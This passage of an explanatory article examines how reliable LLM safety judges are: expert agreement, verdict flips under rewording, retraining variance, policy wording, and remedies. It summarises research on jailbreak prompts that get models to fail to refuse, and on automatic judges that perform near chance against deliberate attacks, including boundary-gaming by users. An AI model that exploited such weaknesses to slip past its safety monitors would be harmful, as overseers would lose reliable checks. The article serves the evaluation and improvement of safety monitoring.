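Experts sometimes agree more closely than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbot conversations using detailed criteria had an agreement of about 0.77. The two studies used different criteria and different material, so the comparison does not prove that the criteria caused the higher agreement, but it shows that a company should measure its own experts' agreement before blaming disagreement on the subject.

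Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Three experts rarely make the same mistake by chance, but they may all overlook the same thing if they had the same training. Suppose that in 18 of the 900 pairs the rewording changed the right label, all three experts missed it, and the judge correctly flipped on 16 of them. Then only 34 of the remaining 882 pairs contain an excess flip, and the true excess rate is 3.9 percent instead of 5.6 percent.

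Replacing the experts with language models would save money, but the models may share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author labelled 50 answers without seeing the verdicts of four model judges. All four models were more permissive than the stricter clinician, so a panel of models can agree and still be too lenient.

### How far safety judges change their verdicts

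*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) roughly follows the first three steps. A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three styles. People labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and matched them 99 to 100 percent of the time, so the right verdict hardly ever changed. Yet in one style, the judge from the HarmBench test suite missed 36 percent of the harmful answers, up from 12 percent. ShieldGemma missed 70 percent, up from 50, while LLaMA Guard missed 2 percent, down from 4.

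The answers and their labels were the same for every judge, so these differences come from the judges. But the samples were small. An increase of 24 percentage points among 50 harmful answers means 12 more misses. The rates are also net figures, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions can cancel out.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how the same change to a set of replies affected the verdicts of four chat models. The change reversed 19.9 percent of one model's correct verdicts, but at most 3.5 percent for the other three. Giving the most affected model different grading instructions reduced its figure to 1.7 percent.

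Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that LLM judges recognise overt harm such as violence more reliably than unsafe financial advice, and that language and style affect the judges' consistency. A single flip rate for all subjects can therefore be misleading.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models with several rewordings of each answer. At least one rewording reversed the verdict for less than 1 percent of the original answers that a model had confidently rated safe. Depending on the model, the share was 36 to 75 percent for answers confidently rated unsafe and 24 to 83 percent for answers with middling scores.

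The middling scores describe the model's uncertainty and don't show that the answers were ambiguous, since people might have found the same answers clear. A small language model both wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the original meaning. Some may not have, in which case the flips may have been correct. Blind labels from experts would settle both points.

### What retraining can show

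Retraining with a different random seed produces another model for the same task from the same data. If an excess flip occurs in one model but not the other, something about the individual training run must have contributed to it.

Retraining a model can change many of its predictions. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 copies of an image classifier for each source of randomness they studied. The copies were about 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, but two copies disagreed on 10.7 percent of the images on average. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent caused almost as much disagreement, 10.6 percent. They call this instability, by analogy with numerical analysis, but in that field's terms it is closer to ill-conditioning, because a tiny change in the starting point is magnified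 in the outcome of training.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use "underspecification" to mean that the data and the training method do not single out one model. Training runs with different random seeds can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about individual cases.

The same thing happens with judgments about harmful text. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained classifiers of toxic comments with new seeds, and the decision changed for about 30 percent of the texts. Human raters had been unanimous on some of these texts, so ambiguity cannot explain all the changes. The 30 percent counts every text on which any of the copies disagreed, so it is not comparable with the 10.7 percent for pairs of image classifiers.

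For language models, it matters which stage of training one repeats. A language model is first pretrained on a huge collection of text, then trained further, including to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, made 150 small models from 25 collections of text. They pretrained three models on each collection, then made two safety-trained versions of each pretrained model, using the same training but different seeds. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around refusals, and compared these rates between models.

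| What differs between two models | Correlation of their failure rates |
|---|---|
| Seed of the later training only | 0.984 |
| Seed of the pretraining as well | 0.811 |
| Text collection as well | 0.779 |

A company that repeats only the later training will therefore find that its copies fail on almost the same inputs. It might blame the data or the task, although a model from another pretraining run on the same data could fail on different inputs. Even the lowest correlation is high, partly because some prompts are harder for every model and all the models compared had the same safety training.

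The results differ for a model's overall failure rate, where the text collection accounted for 49 percent of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the seed of the later training for 19 percent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that the seed of later training can affect the overall rate. In the most extreme case, the same model trained further on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

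Few companies can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model, so they will often have to rely on models from other families. In the invented example, suppose the company can retrain its judge ten times from scratch. Of the 50 excess flips, 30 occur in only a few copies, so they depend on the training run. The other 20 occur in all ten copies. Of these, 15 occur only in this family, so they depend on its data or design. Models from other families also flip on the last five. All the models may have learned the same misleading pattern from similar data, as image classifiers do, or the experts may have overlooked something. The company should mix these five pairs with others and give them to new experts who do not know which ones are in doubt.

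Retraining on the same data also doesn't test the variation that comes from the choice of training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) stresses that the training data are themselves a sample, and that a different sample would have produced a different model. For scientific data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that bagging, which trains each model on a random selection of the examples, consistently reduced the changes in predictions caused by a new sample, while combining models with different seeds did not.

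A first check may take less compute than retraining the model many times. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) calculated a stability measure from a single model and compared it with the predictions of 40 retrained ones. Predictions with high stability rarely changed. The tasks used tabular data, such as bank records, so someone would have to confirm that the measure also works for safety verdicts.

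### Changing the policy without changing the judge

A policy text determines the right label and is also part of the judge's input. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning does not change the right labels, so any verdict flips beyond the usual noise come from the judge. Changing the policy's meaning changes the task, so some verdicts should change.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* The LLM judges decided whether an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a policy. Three people checked rewordings of the policy for six aspects of meaning, such as scope and exceptions, and accepted a rewording only if they all agreed that nothing had changed. The table shows how often verdicts flipped with these rewordings, after subtracting the flips when the same input was run again. The last column shows the flips when a lenient policy replaced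 a strict one.

| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Additional flips from equivalent wording | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the first column subtracted, GPT-5.4-mini would look nearly twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.9 against 4.3 percent), although most of its flips were noise. The additional flips also occurred on clear cases, where human labels agreed under a strict and a lenient standard, and amounted to 2.7 to 6.5 percent of those cases for the four smaller judges. Any two judges mostly flipped on different cases, which is further evidence that the cause lies in the judges.

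Weng and colleagues' results suggest a milder conclusion than theirs, which is that the judges react about equally strongly to meaningful and meaningless changes and cannot tell them apart. The most disruptive kind of equivalent rewording reversed at most 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the noise, while the lenient policy reversed at least 32 percent, and 515 of those 516 reversals went in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues also object that 31 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's flips were on clear cases with equivalent wording. Noise probably explains most of these flips, since that judge flipped no more often with new wording than with identical input.

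A judge's results under one policy may not hold under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest additional flips of the four smaller judges under the main policy, but the most under a second one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that safety judges largely apply their own standard of what is unsafe when given a different policy, which seems to contradict the last column of the table. The two results could both be true if a judge can become more lenient when instructed to, but still fails to apply a policy that defines "unsafe" in an unfamiliar way.

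In the invented example, suppose a clearer policy lets the experts agree on 45 of the 60 split pairs, much as a revised codebook increased agreement about political texts. The old policy then caused those 45 splits. If the judge's verdicts on these pairs still don't match the new labels, it has either misapplied the new policy or ignored it, and further work on the wording may not help. Running another judge under the same policy would show whether a judge can follow it. If the company changed the policy and the judge together, it couldn't tell which change had worked.

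### Remedies for each cause

| Finding | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts split on different pairs each time they label | Slips or misread instructions | Better training and checks for the experts |
| Experts split on the same pairs until the policy is clearer | Policy | The clearer policy |
| Experts say that the text leaves out a decisive fact | Missing information | More context, or referral to a person |
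| Experts understand the policy but hold different values | Unresolved question of values | A decision by the people responsible for the policy |
| Experts agree, but only some retrained copies flip | Training run | An average over several copies |
| Experts agree, but all copies of one family flip | Training data or design | Different training, or another family |
| Experts agree, but models of every family flip | Shared weakness, or a mistake by the experts | New labels, then new training data |

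More context helps when the text alone cannot determine the answer. For example, whether advice about fasting is harmful may depend on whether the reader has an eating disorder. Rewording the policy or improving the judge won't reveal this, but the chatbot can ask, or the judge can abstain and refer the case to a person. Abstaining works only if the judge can recognise such cases, but disagreement among its copies is an unreliable sign because they also disagree about clear cases.

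Averaging the predictions of several models removes much of the variation between training runs, but not the errors that all the models share. When Summers and Dinneen combined 20 image classifiers into one, two of these combinations disagreed on 2.0 percent of the images, compared with 10.7 percent for single models. Combinations of five disagreed on 4.1 percent. Combining five stages of a single training run, which takes less computation, gave 6.1 percent.

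Smoothing averages a single model's scores over several versions of the same input. For the image classifiers, averaging over mirrored and shifted versions of each picture reduced the disagreement between runs to 6.9 percent. A safety judge could average over rewordings in the same way. But if some rewordings change the right verdict, averaging will hide the difference and raise the rate of missed changes.

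Pinneri and Louizos instead trained their guard models to give all rewordings of an answer a similar score. This reduced the average flip rate by 45 to 81 percent, and accuracy rose for five of the six models. When the shared target was the plain average of the rewordings' scores, the models flipped even less often, but they drifted towards labelling everything safe and became less accurate. The better method used a more cautious target when a few rewordings looked much safer than the rest.

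The benefit extended only partly to unfamiliar styles. For two of the models, flips became less common among answers first rated confidently unsafe but more common among those first rated confidently safe. The flip rate for the confidently safe answers rose from 6.5 to 10.0 percent in one model and from 18.9 to 26.9 percent in the other. A company that retrains its judge therefore needs to repeat the comparison with expert labels, using kinds of rewording absent from training.

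### Deliberate misuse

The excess rate of 5.6 percent applies only to the rewordings in the test. As with images, testing random changes reveals little about what a deliberate search for the worst one could find. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automatic judges that had done well on ordinary material performed close to chance on the output of deliberate attacks. Specialists therefore have to test for misuse separately, and people have to label the results because an automatic judge may fail on them.

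Removing every excess flip would still not make the system safe. Suppose a bank must report each cash deposit of €10,000 or more, and a program applies this rule without error. Its verdict correctly changes between €9,999 and €10,000, but a customer can avoid a report by keeping each deposit just below the limit. The bank can prevent this only by changing the task, for instance by adding up all the deposits a customer makes in a month.

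Safety policies have boundaries of this kind too, and people can choose which side of a boundary their requests fall on. Where the policy is unclear, they may also get a permissive verdict that nobody can show to be wrong. In the invented example, the 36 flips that followed a change in the right label and the 24 on split pairs do not count against the judge, but some of them could still lead to harm. As with the deposits, it can help to give the judge more information, such as the whole conversation instead of a single message.
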